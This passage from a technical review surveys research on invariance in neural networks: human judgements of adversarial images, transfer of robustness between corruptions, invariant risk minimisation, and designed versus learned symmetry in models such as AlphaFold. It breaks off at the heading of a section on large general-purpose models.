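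But the MNIST row shows why this doesn't settle the matter. Half of 0.737 is 0.37, so the nearest-class rule gives the same answer after any change of size 0.3 to a training digit. Yet people relabelled between 21% and 26% of test digits after changes of that size. The altered digits are meaningful images that the dataset doesn't contain. We can't learn much from the distance between images in a dataset about how small a change would make a person see a different object, so for natural images someone has to ask people.

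### Natural images

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, did so for CIFAR-10. They first trained many networks adversarially and fitted the loss to the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. With training images of perfect quality, E corresponds to an accuracy under attack of about 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips. Their best network reached 73.7% under AutoAttack.

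Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that this network got wrong. The researchers called an image valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, meaning they no longer fitted their labels. In 39% of those, a majority of the people made the same mistake as the network. If people labelled all the other images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.5%.

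The agreement between the two 90% figures is suggestive, but one is a long extrapolation and the other comes from three colleagues looking at tiny pictures. The network changed its answer on these images, so they are not invariance-based adversarial examples. On the roughly 280 deceptive ones, people changed their answer too, but the benchmark counted the network's change as an error. To be marked correct on those, a network would have to ignore a change that people see. So the conflict that Tramèr and colleagues described exists on natural images at the usual limit, but by this evidence it affects only around 3% of the test set. The true share could be higher, because excessive invariance would show up among the 7,371 images on which the network kept its answer, and the researchers assumed, without checking, that people would label those correctly.

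Stronger networks are still well below the ceiling. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, at 75.3% robust accuracy. That model applies *MeanSparse* (2024), a method for adjusting a network's features after training, to Bartoldson and colleagues' design. With the best model still 15 points below the ceiling, excessive sensitivity remains a much bigger problem than excessive invariance at this perturbation limit.

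At larger perturbation limits, a robust model would ignore changes that alter what people see. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used adversarially trained networks to design perturbations of ImageNet photographs, then showed the results to people for a fifth of a second. At an ℓ2 length of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers targeted one of nine categories, people chose it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Perturbations designed with an ordinary network had little effect on people. A network that kept its original answer under every perturbation up to length 30 would therefore disagree with people about most of these pictures. Current defences are designed for much smaller perturbations, as the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 per value allows a length of at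 most about 6.

### Images that look like nothing

Robust networks can be less invariant than ordinary ones in some respects. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied all the inputs that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. To sample these inputs, they started from random noise and adjusted it until the network was confident. They estimated that the samples for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network vary in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Most of the samples look like noise. Across 18 networks, samples from the more robust ones varied in fewer dimensions, down to about 250.

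Adversarial training seems to make a network's answers more stable near real images and to make it accept fewer meaningless images far from them. Some of the second effect may come from the 90% confidence threshold. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident even on test images they classify correctly, so fewer inputs of any kind will pass it.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, found no such benefit from adversarial training. Borji's attack makes large, visible changes to an image while keeping the network's answer the same. On CIFAR-10 the attacked network stayed at 100% accuracy, while a separately trained network fell to about 49%, and a pilot with five people also found a large gap. An adversarially trained network was just as easy to attack. The altered images become coloured noise rather than another object, so their true label is ⊥ and they fall outside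 Tramèr and colleagues' definition. The attack searches for directions in which a particular network's answer is stable. Its success shows that such directions exist, even in a network trained to resist small perturbations, but is only weak evidence of how often a network would ignore a meaningful change that nobody had designed for it.

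## Whether robustness to one kind of change carries over to another

In experiments by Borji and by Kamath and colleagues, making a model robust to one kind of change did not make it robust to another. The heuristic depends on this kind of transfer. Developers can train only on the changes they have thought of, so invariance is much more valuable if it also protects a model from changes they haven't. Researchers have tested whether robustness carries over most thoroughly with random noise, and their results seem to conflict.

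### Three experiments on noise

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday classes, such as dog and car, and trained a separate network from scratch on each of several distortions. Every network beat human observers on its own distortion, but the advantage rarely carried over to other distortions. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. The two look much alike to people, yet a network trained on the first did no better than chance on the second. Networks trained on eight distortions at once, but not on one of these two noises, still reached only 11% to 14% accuracy on the noise left out, compared with over 70% for a network trained on it and about 6% for guessing.

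Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned a ResNet already trained on ImageNet, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to half of the images. Average accuracy on Hendrycks and Dietterich's fifteen corruptions rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. Three of those corruptions are kinds of noise, so a fairer comparison excludes them. On the other twelve, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

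Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, compared training with random noise to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The table shows their results averaged within each type of corruption. The digital corruptions are contrast changes, pixelation, JPEG compression and elastic warping.

| Corruptions | Standard training | Noise on every image | Noise on half the images | Adversarial training |
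|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 52.9% | 84.6% | 89.8% | 81.6% |
| Blur | 74.8% | 75.7% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| Weather | 86.3% | 83.9% | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| Digital | 79.2% | 78.7% | 82.5% | 82.6% |
| All fifteen | 74.6% | 80.5% | 85.0% | 83.4% |

Training with noise added to every image greatly improved accuracy on noisy images, barely improved it on blurred ones, and slightly reduced it on other corruptions. Kireev and colleagues say that adversarial training, by contrast, helped with every type of corruption. Their own figures don't quite support this for weather, where a fall on fog from 88.5% to 77.5% outweighed the gains on snow and frost. Accuracy on low-contrast images also fell, from 76.4% to 63.5%.

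Adversarial training had an advantage over random noise on blur, weather and digital corruptions, which neither method had trained on. When noise was added to only half the training images, the two methods gave almost identical results.

### Why the results differ

Kireev and colleagues explain why clean images matter so much in training. Gaussian noise in thousands of dimensions has nearly the same length every time. On CIFAR-10, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per value has a length of about 2.8, so training only on noisy images includes almost no smaller perturbations. When they measured the network's loss at different noise levels, it was lowest near the level used in training and rose on both sides. The network had overfitted to the amount of noise as well as the kind, which didn't happen with adversarial training.

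The effect was larger on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with a hundred classes. Adding noise to every training image lowered average accuracy on corrupted images from 47.5% to 46.7%, whereas adding it to half of them raised that accuracy to 55.2% but lowered accuracy on clean images by about three points. Kireev and colleagues trained these networks from scratch, so fine-tuning can't be essential to Rusak and colleagues' success, though it may have helped them keep their clean accuracy.

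The strength of the noise matters too. Rusak and colleagues found that a noise level of 0.5 worked best for their network, and that mixing several levels was worse for corruptions other than noise. They note that Geirhos and colleagues used far stronger noise. Geirhos and colleagues also turned the photographs grey and cut their contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise, so a network had to cope with three changes at once. Their result shows that transfer can fail completely, but it is weak evidence about the effects of milder noise.

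Attack size makes a similar difference in adversarial training. Kireev and colleagues' networks averaged 82.7% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 corruptions when trained with attacks limited to 1/255 per pixel value, but 73.8%, slightly below standard training, with the usual limit of 8/255. This probably explains why Rusak and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet's corruptions from 39.2% to 29.1%, since they tested published networks that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. But even well-tuned adversarial training gained less than one point on ImageNet-100, so the large improvement on CIFAR-10 may not be typical.

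In the other direction, training on random noise gave some, but limited, protection against attacks. Under a tiny attack of 0.001 per pixel value, Rusak and colleagues' noise-trained network had 28.1% accuracy, compared with 18.1% for the original network and 58.5% for an adversarially trained one.

Another way to keep some of the training data clean is to add noise to only part of each image. In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) add it to a randomly placed square, a method they call Patch Gaussian. On CIFAR-10, noise over the whole image cut the average corruption error by 11% relative to a baseline network, but by only 0.5% on corruptions other than noise. Patch Gaussian cut the error by 20% overall and by 14% on corruptions other than noise. It also raised clean accuracy from 96.2% to 96.6%, while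 whole-image noise lowered it to 94.1%. On ImageNet, however, a ResNet-50 trained with Patch Gaussian made only 3% fewer errors than the baseline on corruptions other than noise.

### Coarse and fine detail

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, propose a frequency-based explanation for why robustness to fog and contrast changes falls when so much else improves. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry gradual changes across the picture, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Natural images have most of their energy in the low frequencies, whereas Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly across all frequencies, so noise damages fine detail most. A network trained on noise learns to ignore that detail and rely on the coarse pattern, which fog and contrast changes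 alter.

In Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, noise training raised accuracy on shot noise (the grain in photographs taken in poor light) from 68% to 92% but lowered accuracy on fog from 90% to 72%. To check the explanation, they put a filter in front of an ordinary network to remove fine detail. As they expected, accuracy improved on noise and blur and fell on fog and contrast.

By this account, training on low-frequency noise should also protect against fog. Yin and colleagues made "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency, and trained a network on it. Accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%, even though the network became more robust to single low-frequency waves. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail fairly easily, but not the low frequencies, where natural images hold most of their information. So frequency is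 a good guide to what noise training will do, but developers can't rely on it to choose an augmentation for a given corruption.

### Resemblance between training and test

A better predictor is how closely the training images resemble the corrupted ones, as judged by a network. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, describe each transformation t by its average effect on a network's last hidden layer, φ:

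f(t) = the average over images x of φ(t(x)) − φ(x)

They then draw up to 100,000 random transformations from an augmentation scheme and measure the distance from the corruption to the nearest one, because a few similar examples are enough to make a network robust. In one test, they trained networks on impulse noise (scattered extreme pixels) and motion blur in varying proportions, and error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

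Mintun and colleagues trained networks with 512 augmentation schemes, made from every combination of nine simple operations. For 12 of the 15 CIFAR-10 corruptions, the rank correlation between error and the scheme's distance from the corruption was above 0.6, so closer schemes generally gave lower error. Brightness was an exception. Some resemblances are easy to miss. None of the operations is a blur, but overlaying several sideways-shifted copies of a picture produces something like motion blur, and schemes that did this handled motion blur better.

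It is not always clear whether a corruption counts as unseen, because training may include similar changes. In Yin and colleagues' tests, AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image operations, raised average accuracy on the CIFAR-10 corruptions from 77% to 86%, and accuracy reached 95% on both fog and contrast. They had first removed its brightness and contrast operations, but some of the remaining operations may still resemble the test corruptions. Yin and colleagues also trained networks on all the corruptions except the one being tested. In their results, this beat standard training on 12 of the 13 corruptions they tried, and accuracy on impulse noise rose from 54% to 90%. Geirhos and colleagues had found almost no benefit in the same kind of experiment. One likely reason for the difference is that Yin and colleagues' training set usually still contained a corruption very similar to the missing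 one. For example, shot noise resembles speckle noise, and two of the blurs resemble each other.

Mintun and colleagues therefore built a second benchmark from corruptions that are far from the standard ones by their measure. Augmentation schemes designed for robustness did significantly worse on it, though some still beat the baseline. This suggests that some of the progress on the standard benchmark carries over to other corruptions, while some comes from training on augmentations that closely resemble the test corruptions.

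Transfer is weaker still when the images differ in content. In Kireev and colleagues' ImageNet-100 experiments, adding noise to half the training images raised accuracy on corrupted images by nearly eight points, but accuracy on paintings, sculptures and other renditions fell from 33.2% to 32.6%. On a set of photographs chosen to be difficult, it fell from 5.9% to 5.7%. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) nevertheless calls augmentation a dominant direction in work on corruption robustness.

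### Noise shaped by a particular change

If resemblance inside the network is what matters, a developer could skip the altered images and train on the effect they have on the network's activations. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, tried this in June 2026. Their motivation was biological, since neurons in the cortex respond differently each time an animal sees the same thing, and this variability may be useful. They worked mainly with a small convolutional network and Fashion-MNIST:

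1. Train the network on clean images.
2. Run the training images through it both clean and altered, for example by motion blur, and record how the activations in one layer differ.
3. Calculate the covariance of these differences, which describes the directions in which the alteration pushes the activations and how strongly.
4. Freeze the network up to that layer, then retrain the later layers on clean images while adding Gaussian noise with the same covariance.

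The later layers learn to tolerate movement in the directions the alteration produces. For comparison, the researchers added unstructured noise with the same total strength, spread equally in all directions. In these results, the change at test time matches the one that shaped the noise. AutoPGD is a self-adjusting version of PGD, used here with a limit of 0.16 per pixel.

| Change at test time | Structured noise | Unstructured noise | No noise |
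|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 64% | 29% | 30% |
| Rotation | 63% | 30% | 28% |
| Lower contrast | 49% | 16% | 23% |
| Gaussian noise | 82% | 62% | 59% |
| Elastic warping | 77% | 79% | 79% |
| AutoPGD attack | 33% | 4% | 0% |

Structure clearly helps, except with elastic warping. But when Preble and colleagues shaped the noise with one corruption and tested the network on another, it usually gave little or no protection. Noise shaped by rotation, motion blur, perspective changes or a black square over part of the image helped only against the same change. The main exceptions were Gaussian and impulse noise, which protected against each other, and snow, which protected against changes in brightness. One would expect these exceptions from Mintun and colleagues' account, since the two changes in each pair affect the image in similar ways.

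Protection against attacks transferred much better. Noise shaped by AutoPGD, ordinary PGD or a one-step attack protected about equally well against all three. Noise shaped by the effect of random Gaussian noise was nearly as good. Under a weak AutoPGD attack (0.04), it gave 69% accuracy, compared with 72% for noise shaped by AutoPGD. Under a strong one (0.18), it did better, with 33% compared with 25%. This somewhat supports the view that tolerance of random noise helps against attackers, if the noise has the right shape inside the network. Noise shaped by impulse noise or snow gave less protection against attacks, and noise shaped by the other corruptions gave little or none.

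Structured noise gave modest robustness in absolute terms. Accuracy under a PGD attack of 0.1 was 57%, compared with 74% for adversarial training, and stronger structured noise lowered accuracy on clean images. Random noise in a network can keep an attack from finding adversarial examples, as happened with Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence, so an attack that averages over many samples of the noise would be a better test. Structured noise also helped a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, but Preble and colleagues did not test transfer between changes in that model. They conclude that the method protects against a limited set of related changes and does not produce a universal invariance.

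### Invariance across environments

When photographs come from a new country, a developer has no known transformation to train on, but may have data from several countries. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) use such data to look for a different kind of invariance, in which a feature's relationship to the label stays the same in every environment, meaning each place, time or condition in which data were collected.

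Their example is a network that has to tell cows from camels. Most cows in its training data stand on grass and most camels on sand, so it learns to classify the landscape and misclassifies cows on beaches. If 80% of the cows in one country are on grass and 90% in another, the difference shows that the link between cows and grass is unreliable. Developers normally pool the photographs from both countries, which discards this information.

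Formally, a representation Φ turns the input into features, a classifier w turns the features into a prediction, and R_e is the average loss in environment e. The method solves

minimise over Φ and w the sum of R_e(w∘Φ) over all environments e, such that w is the best possible classifier on Φ in every e

This is hard to optimise, so in practice Arjovsky and colleagues fix w at 1, let Φ make the prediction, and add a penalty:

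minimise over Φ the sum over e of [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(wΦ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

If the slope isn't zero, scaling the prediction up or down would reduce the loss in that environment, so the prediction isn't the best one there.

To see how the penalty works, suppose a model is trained with squared error to output +1 for cows and −1 for camels. The background matches the animal (grass for cows, sand for camels) 80% of the time in country A and 90% in country B, and the animal's blurry outline indicates the correct animal 75% of the time in both. On the pooled data, the best rule based only on the background outputs +0.7 for grass and −0.7 for sand. The best rule based only on the outline outputs +0.5 for a cow-like outline and −0.5 for a camel-like one.

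| Rule | Loss in A | Loss in B | Slope in A | Slope in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| Outline | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary training selects the background rule, because its total loss is 1.02 and the outline rule's is 1.50. The penalty adds 0.039λ to the background rule's loss and nothing to the outline rule's, so the outline rule has the lower total once λ is above about 12. Switching to the outline rule lowers accuracy in the training countries from 85% to 75%. But in a third country, where the background matches only 10% of the time, the outline rule's accuracy is still 75%, while the background rule's is 10%.

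The method can rule out an unreliable clue only if the clue's relationship to the label differs between environments. If the background matched 85% of the time in both countries, it would look as reliable as the outline and incur no penalty. Even when unreliable clues do differ between environments, their differences can cancel out. Suppose the lighting is also a clue, correct 90% of the time in A and 80% in B, the reverse of the background, and the two clues err independently. A rule that weights them equally has the same relationship to the label in both countries. With suitable scaling, this rule incurs no penalty and has a loss of only 0.34 in each country, so the method chooses it over the outline, even though both clues may fail in the next country.

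Rosenfeld and colleagues derived a general result about this weakness in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020). In their linear model, the method can rely on unreliable features unless the environments outnumber them. The example has two of each. They also showed that with non-linear features, the method can fail badly when the new data differ enough from the training data, which is the situation it was designed for.

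Tests on real datasets have also been discouraging. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the method's inventors, compared it and its rivals on a common benchmark, carefully tuned ordinary training performed about as well. The cow example suggests one difficulty. A developer who chooses λ by accuracy on spare photographs from the training countries will favour the background rule, which scores 85% there. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) extends the method to learning without labels. But a developer with only a few environments has little reason to expect the penalty to find the stable features, and ordinary training on the same data is a simpler place to start.

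## Whether invariance should be designed in or learned from data

When developers know which transformation should not change the answer, they can build the symmetry into the network's layers or train an ordinary network on transformed copies of the data so that it learns the symmetry. They don't need to search for invariances across environments.

A symmetry designed into a model holds exactly, whatever values the weights take. A rotation-equivariant network trained on molecules in one orientation does equally well on the same molecules in every other orientation. It also doesn't need extra data and capacity to learn the same pattern separately in each orientation.

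Learning a symmetry from data is simpler than building it into the model. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) explains that equivariant layers often run slowly because they don't fit the large matrix multiplications that chips do best, and that they can be hard to train at scale. Data augmentation works with any architecture, and a developer can drop it for a task where the symmetry doesn't hold. Supporters of learned symmetry also cite the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's argument that general methods which improve with more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge.

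Some of the disagreement arises because studies measure different things. Besides accuracy, a study may measure exactness, which is how closely the output follows the symmetry when the input is transformed. A classifier that gives an image of a cat a "cat" score of 0.9 upright and 0.7 sideways is accurate in both positions but not exactly invariant. Most studies that compare designed and learned symmetry measure accuracy or exactness, not robustness, so they provide little evidence about attacks.

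### AlphaFold drops its built-in symmetry

The best-known example of a switch from designed to learned symmetry is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. AlphaFold 2 produced its structures with a module that was equivariant to rotations and shifts in three dimensions. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains that this is because a protein has no natural orientation, yet a computer represents a slightly rotated copy with a completely different set of numbers.

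AlphaFold 3 replaced this module with a diffusion model, which starts from random atom positions and removes the noise in steps. *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction* reports that the new model works directly on atom coordinates and no longer needs the reference frames that AlphaFold 2 attached to each amino acid. The developers, quoted by Lippmann and Hamprecht, found that the architecture didn't need invariance or equivariance to rotations and shifts, and left it out "to simplify the machine learning architecture". They relied on data augmentation instead.

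*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* reports that the model, which has no built-in equivariance, is much more accurate than earlier specialised tools on several kinds of molecular complex. Excellent accuracy on this task therefore doesn't require built-in equivariance. But the result doesn't show that removing it helped, because AlphaFold 3 also adopted diffusion and covered many more kinds of molecule. A fair test has to compare models with and without built-in equivariance that are otherwise as similar as possible.

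### Accuracy as data and compute grow

In *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) ran such a test. They compared a standard transformer with one that was equivariant to rotations, shifts and mirror images but otherwise as similar as they could make it. Each network received data on three to ten rigid objects at two moments and had to predict where the objects would be next as they fell and collided.

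One set of experiments fixed the training compute and varied the number of distinct training examples by five orders of magnitude. With few examples, the equivariant transformer was far more accurate than the ordinary one. Augmentation closed this gap when the ordinary transformer made thousands of passes through the data, with new random transformations on each pass. When there was enough data for a single pass, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant transformer was still more accurate.

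In another set, Brehmer and colleagues gave both networks practically unlimited data and varied the compute, C, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. They fitted these formulas to the lowest loss each network could reach:

ordinary transformer: loss = 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant transformer: loss = 0.14 / C^0.236

Over this range, the equivariant transformer's loss was about half that of the ordinary transformer. By the first formula, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much compute to halve its loss. However, C is a theoretical count, and two networks with the same C could differ tenfold in actual training time. The equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently, so much of its advantage could disappear in practice.

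The formulas also don't settle whether the bitter lesson applies here. They predict that the curves cross at about 10²⁷ operations, beyond which the ordinary transformer would perform better. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁹, and the two exponents are uncertain enough that the curves may never cross.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of building in symmetry grows with scale. They trained four kinds of network on 34 million examples to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. As compute increased, error fell faster for the networks that used the symmetry than for the unconstrained one, and fastest for the network with the most detailed geometric features. The pattern also held when they measured compute in training hours on identical hardware, which avoids the main weakness of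 Brehmer and colleagues' comparison.

They also tried to teach the unconstrained network the symmetry by adding a loss term for its errors on randomly rotated molecules, but this didn't provide the same benefit. Averaging the network's predictions over several rotations at test time lowered the error by a constant factor, but the error didn't fall any faster with compute.

But the four networks differ in more than their symmetry. Within the best-performing family, more detailed geometric features made the error fall faster, even though the simpler version was already equivariant. Some of the advantage that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh attribute to symmetry may therefore come from a better description of the molecule's geometry.

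Lippmann and Hamprecht call the evidence conflicting. They cite experiments in which models trained with augmentation were more accurate when data were limited, while models with built-in equivariance improved faster as the data grew. Brehmer and colleagues, however, found that equivariance helped most when data were scarce. On accuracy alone, it seems reasonable to try both for a new task, though built-in symmetry is probably the better choice for physical simulations like those tested.

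### Orientations missing from the training data

Scaling studies usually test a network on data much like its training data. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (June 2026), Wang studied networks whose training data covered only some orientations. The networks had to predict how a small simulated scene would change in one step.

If both the network f and the true outcome y rotate with the scene, then

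f(gx) − y(gx) = g( f(x) − y(x) )

When an equivariant network is given a rotated scene, its error is the original error, rotated. Rotation doesn't change the error's length, so the error is the same size at every orientation. This is true before and after training, with any amount of data.

Wang compared such a network with two sets of ordinary fully connected networks. One set trained on the whole range of rotations and the other on only part of it (half the circle in two dimensions, or rotations of up to 90 degrees in three). In the table, the error ratio is the error on orientations outside the main training range divided by the error inside it. The symmetry gap measures how far a network is from exact symmetry, as the largest difference between f(gx) and g f(x) relative to the size of the output.

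| Network and rotations in training | Error ratio, 2D | Error ratio, 3D | Symmetry gap, 2D | Symmetry gap, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivariant, no added rotations | 1.00 | 1.00 | about 10⁻⁷ | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Ordinary, whole range | 1.06 | 1.46 | 0.078 | 0.051 |
| Ordinary, part of the range | 30, rising to 49 | 41 to 106 | 0.34 or more | 0.36 or more |

When augmentation covered the whole range of rotations, it nearly matched the designed symmetry on the error ratio, but its symmetry gap was still several hundred thousand times larger. When it covered only part of the range, Wang tried to make up for the missing rotations with up to 16 times as much data and networks up to 313 times the size of the equivariant one. In two dimensions, the error ratio rose from 30 for the smallest network and dataset to 49 for the largest. No combination of network and dataset size in either setting came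 close to an error ratio of 1 or a small symmetry gap.

Extra data reduced the error faster on the covered orientations than on the missing ones, which raises the ratio even if the network got no worse there. A network can also have a ratio of 1 and still have a high error. In a related three-dimensional experiment with 512 training examples, Wang measured error on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. The equivariant network scored 0.43 at every orientation. The ordinary network was more accurate on its training orientations, at 0.22, but far less accurate across all rotations, at 3.15.

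These experiments are tiny. In the partial-coverage test, the equivariant network had about 3,500 parameters and the largest ordinary network had only about a million. Wang also favoured the equivariant network by generating the simulated scenes with the same kinds of operation that it uses. A test on 1,240 recorded robot-arm movements is somewhat more realistic. The two networks were about equally accurate on the recorded orientations, but when Wang rotated the recordings at random, the ordinary network's error rose elevenfold and the equivariant network's didn't change.

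This kind of exactness provides one form of robustness. If the error is the same at every rotation, an attacker gains nothing by searching for the worst rotation, as in Engstrom and colleagues' test. It doesn't protect against an attacker who moves individual points or pixels. The evidence on those attacks is still the disputed results on equivariant image classifiers.

### Which symmetries transformers learn easily

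Wang's ordinary networks were fully connected, and other designs may learn symmetries better. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small two-layer transformers to classify three-dimensional shapes given as sets of points. They varied the kind of transformation and the number of transformed copies of each shape.

The transformers learned invariance to shifts, rotations and changes of scale from only a few copies. Combinations, such as a rotation followed by a shift, were harder. Transformations that distort angles, such as stretching a shape in one direction, were hardest. Even with many more copies, the transformers were less accurate and less invariant on these.

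The researchers explain this by the operations that a transformer already contains:

- For rotations, the useful operation is attention, which decides how strongly one point should influence another from a product of their coordinates. For example, the points (1, 0) and (1, 1) have an inner product of 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1. A quarter turn moves them to (0, 1) and (−1, 1), and the inner product is still 1. If a stretch doubles the first coordinate, it becomes 4. A transformer can therefore become invariant to rotations by learning attention scores close to plain inner products.
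- For shifts, the trained transformers tended to focus all their attention on one landmark point and subtract it from the others. The position of (1, 1) relative to (1, 0) is (0, 1), wherever the whole shape sits. The subtraction needs the residual connection, which adds each layer's input to its output. Without that connection, the transformers could not be both invariant and accurate.
- For scale, the normalisation step inside each layer divides out the overall size of the numbers.

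Santos-Escriche and colleagues also trained on small transformations and tested on larger ones. The transformers stayed approximately invariant beyond the training range, most easily for scale and least easily for shifts. The networks and tasks were different from Wang's, which may be why the results seem to conflict. A fully connected network has no attention step that compares points by inner products, so it has to learn the effect of rotation some other way. Because the transformers were only approximately invariant, they don't offer the guarantee that a designed network does.

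The evidence for these mechanisms comes mainly from inspecting trained networks and training cut-down versions. The researchers leave for future work direct interventions on the mechanisms and tests on larger datasets and other kinds of data. Still, the results suggest why ordinary transformers do so well in chemistry and biology, where shifts and rotations are the main symmetries. They give much less reason to expect augmentation to work as well for an unusual symmetry.

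### When orientation carries information

Both approaches assume that the symmetry holds. If an upside-down 6 looked exactly like a 9, a classifier invariant to half turns would have to give both the same answer. On a test with equal numbers of all ten digits, it would get at most half of the 6s and 9s right, so its accuracy couldn't exceed 90%, however much data it trained on. Augmentation with half turns would cause a similar problem by giving identical images different labels. But a developer who uses augmentation can limit it to small tilts, which is harder to do with a network that has invariance to half turns built in.

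Wang tested a false symmetry by adding a squeeze along one fixed direction to the simulated physics. An equivariant network can't represent this effect because it can't single out one direction. With the strongest squeeze and the most data in the main comparison, its error across all orientations rose from 0.44 to 0.84. The ordinary network was more accurate on its training orientations but slightly less accurate across all orientations, with an error of 0.94.

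When a special direction breaks a symmetry, the developer can sometimes restore the symmetry by including that direction in the input. Gravity breaks rotational symmetry for falling objects, so Brehmer and colleagues gave their networks the direction of gravity and rotated it along with the scene.

A harder case arises when the symmetry is true but the data still favour some orientations. Real handwritten 6s and 9s differ slightly in shape, so a network can tell them apart at any angle, but the angle is a much easier clue. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, developed a test for such preferences in October 2025:

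1. Split the data in half, ignoring the labels.
2. Rotate every example in one half at random.
3. Train a small classifier to tell which examples came from the rotated half.
4. Measure its accuracy on new examples.

The classifier's accuracy is 50%, the same as chance, if the data have no preferred orientation, and can approach 100% if every example has the same orientation. For quarter turns, its maximum is 87.5%, because a quarter of the random turns leave the image unchanged, and those images make up an eighth of the total.

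Handwritten digits from MNIST scored 87%, almost the maximum. ModelNet40, a collection of 3D models of everyday objects, scored 94%. Two collections of small molecules, QM7b and QM9, scored 90% and 98%, even though molecules have no natural orientation. Software or other processing had probably lined the molecules up.

Lawrence and colleagues then trained networks with and without random rotations and tested them on original and rotated data. The first two rows of the table give accuracy. The last two give the error (lower is better) in predicting a molecule's dipole moment, which describes how its electric charge is spread.

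| Data | No augmentation, original test | No augmentation, rotated test | Augmentation, original test | Augmentation, rotated test | Equivariant, original test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.8% | 40.7% | 97.6% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| ModelNet40 | 78.1% | 16.9% | 62.0% | 62.4% | 60.1% |
| QM7b | 0.100 | 0.161 | 0.052 | 0.053 | 0.041 |
| QM9 | 0.275 | 0.471 | 0.245 | 0.243 | 0.131 |

On the original tests, augmentation lowered accuracy slightly on MNIST and by 16 points on ModelNet40, but it reduced error on both molecular datasets. The first diagnostic can't explain this difference, because all four datasets have strong preferred orientations.

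Whether the orientation helps to predict the answer matters more. Lawrence and colleagues tested this by predicting the answer from an estimate of the orientation alone. On ModelNet40, they identified the object 12.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% after random rotation. In the original molecular data, orientation barely helped to predict the properties they tested. When they deliberately lined up the molecules by their dipole moments, orientation became very informative, and an ordinary network without augmentation beat an equivariant one.

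They also proved that augmentation can increase the error of a linear model with more features than training examples, even when the true answer is invariant. This can happen when a feature that depends on orientation is strongly correlated with an invariant feature that matters for the prediction. Augmentation removes the useful information that the first feature carried.

It is less clear why symmetry helps so much with molecules that are already lined up. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that small groups of atoms recur at many angles inside these molecules. The diagnostic scored only 66% when they ran it on such groups from QM9, compared with 98% on whole molecules. A network that recognises a group at any angle can reuse what it has learned, though they haven't shown that this causes the improvement.

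For ModelNet40, the right choice depends on how objects will be oriented in use. The network trained without augmentation is 16 points more accurate if they are always upright, but its accuracy falls to 17% if they can be at any angle. A developer who tests only on upright objects would miss this drop and choose that network.

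## How invariant today's large models are

Small networks that learn one task need either a built-in symmetry or transformed training data to become invariant. Large general-purpose models are trained on so many pictures and phrasings that they might have picked up the everyday invariances without anyone planning it. Tests from 2026 suggest that the newest models have made a lot of progress towards this with text, but much less with pictures.

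### Easy questions, asked again and again

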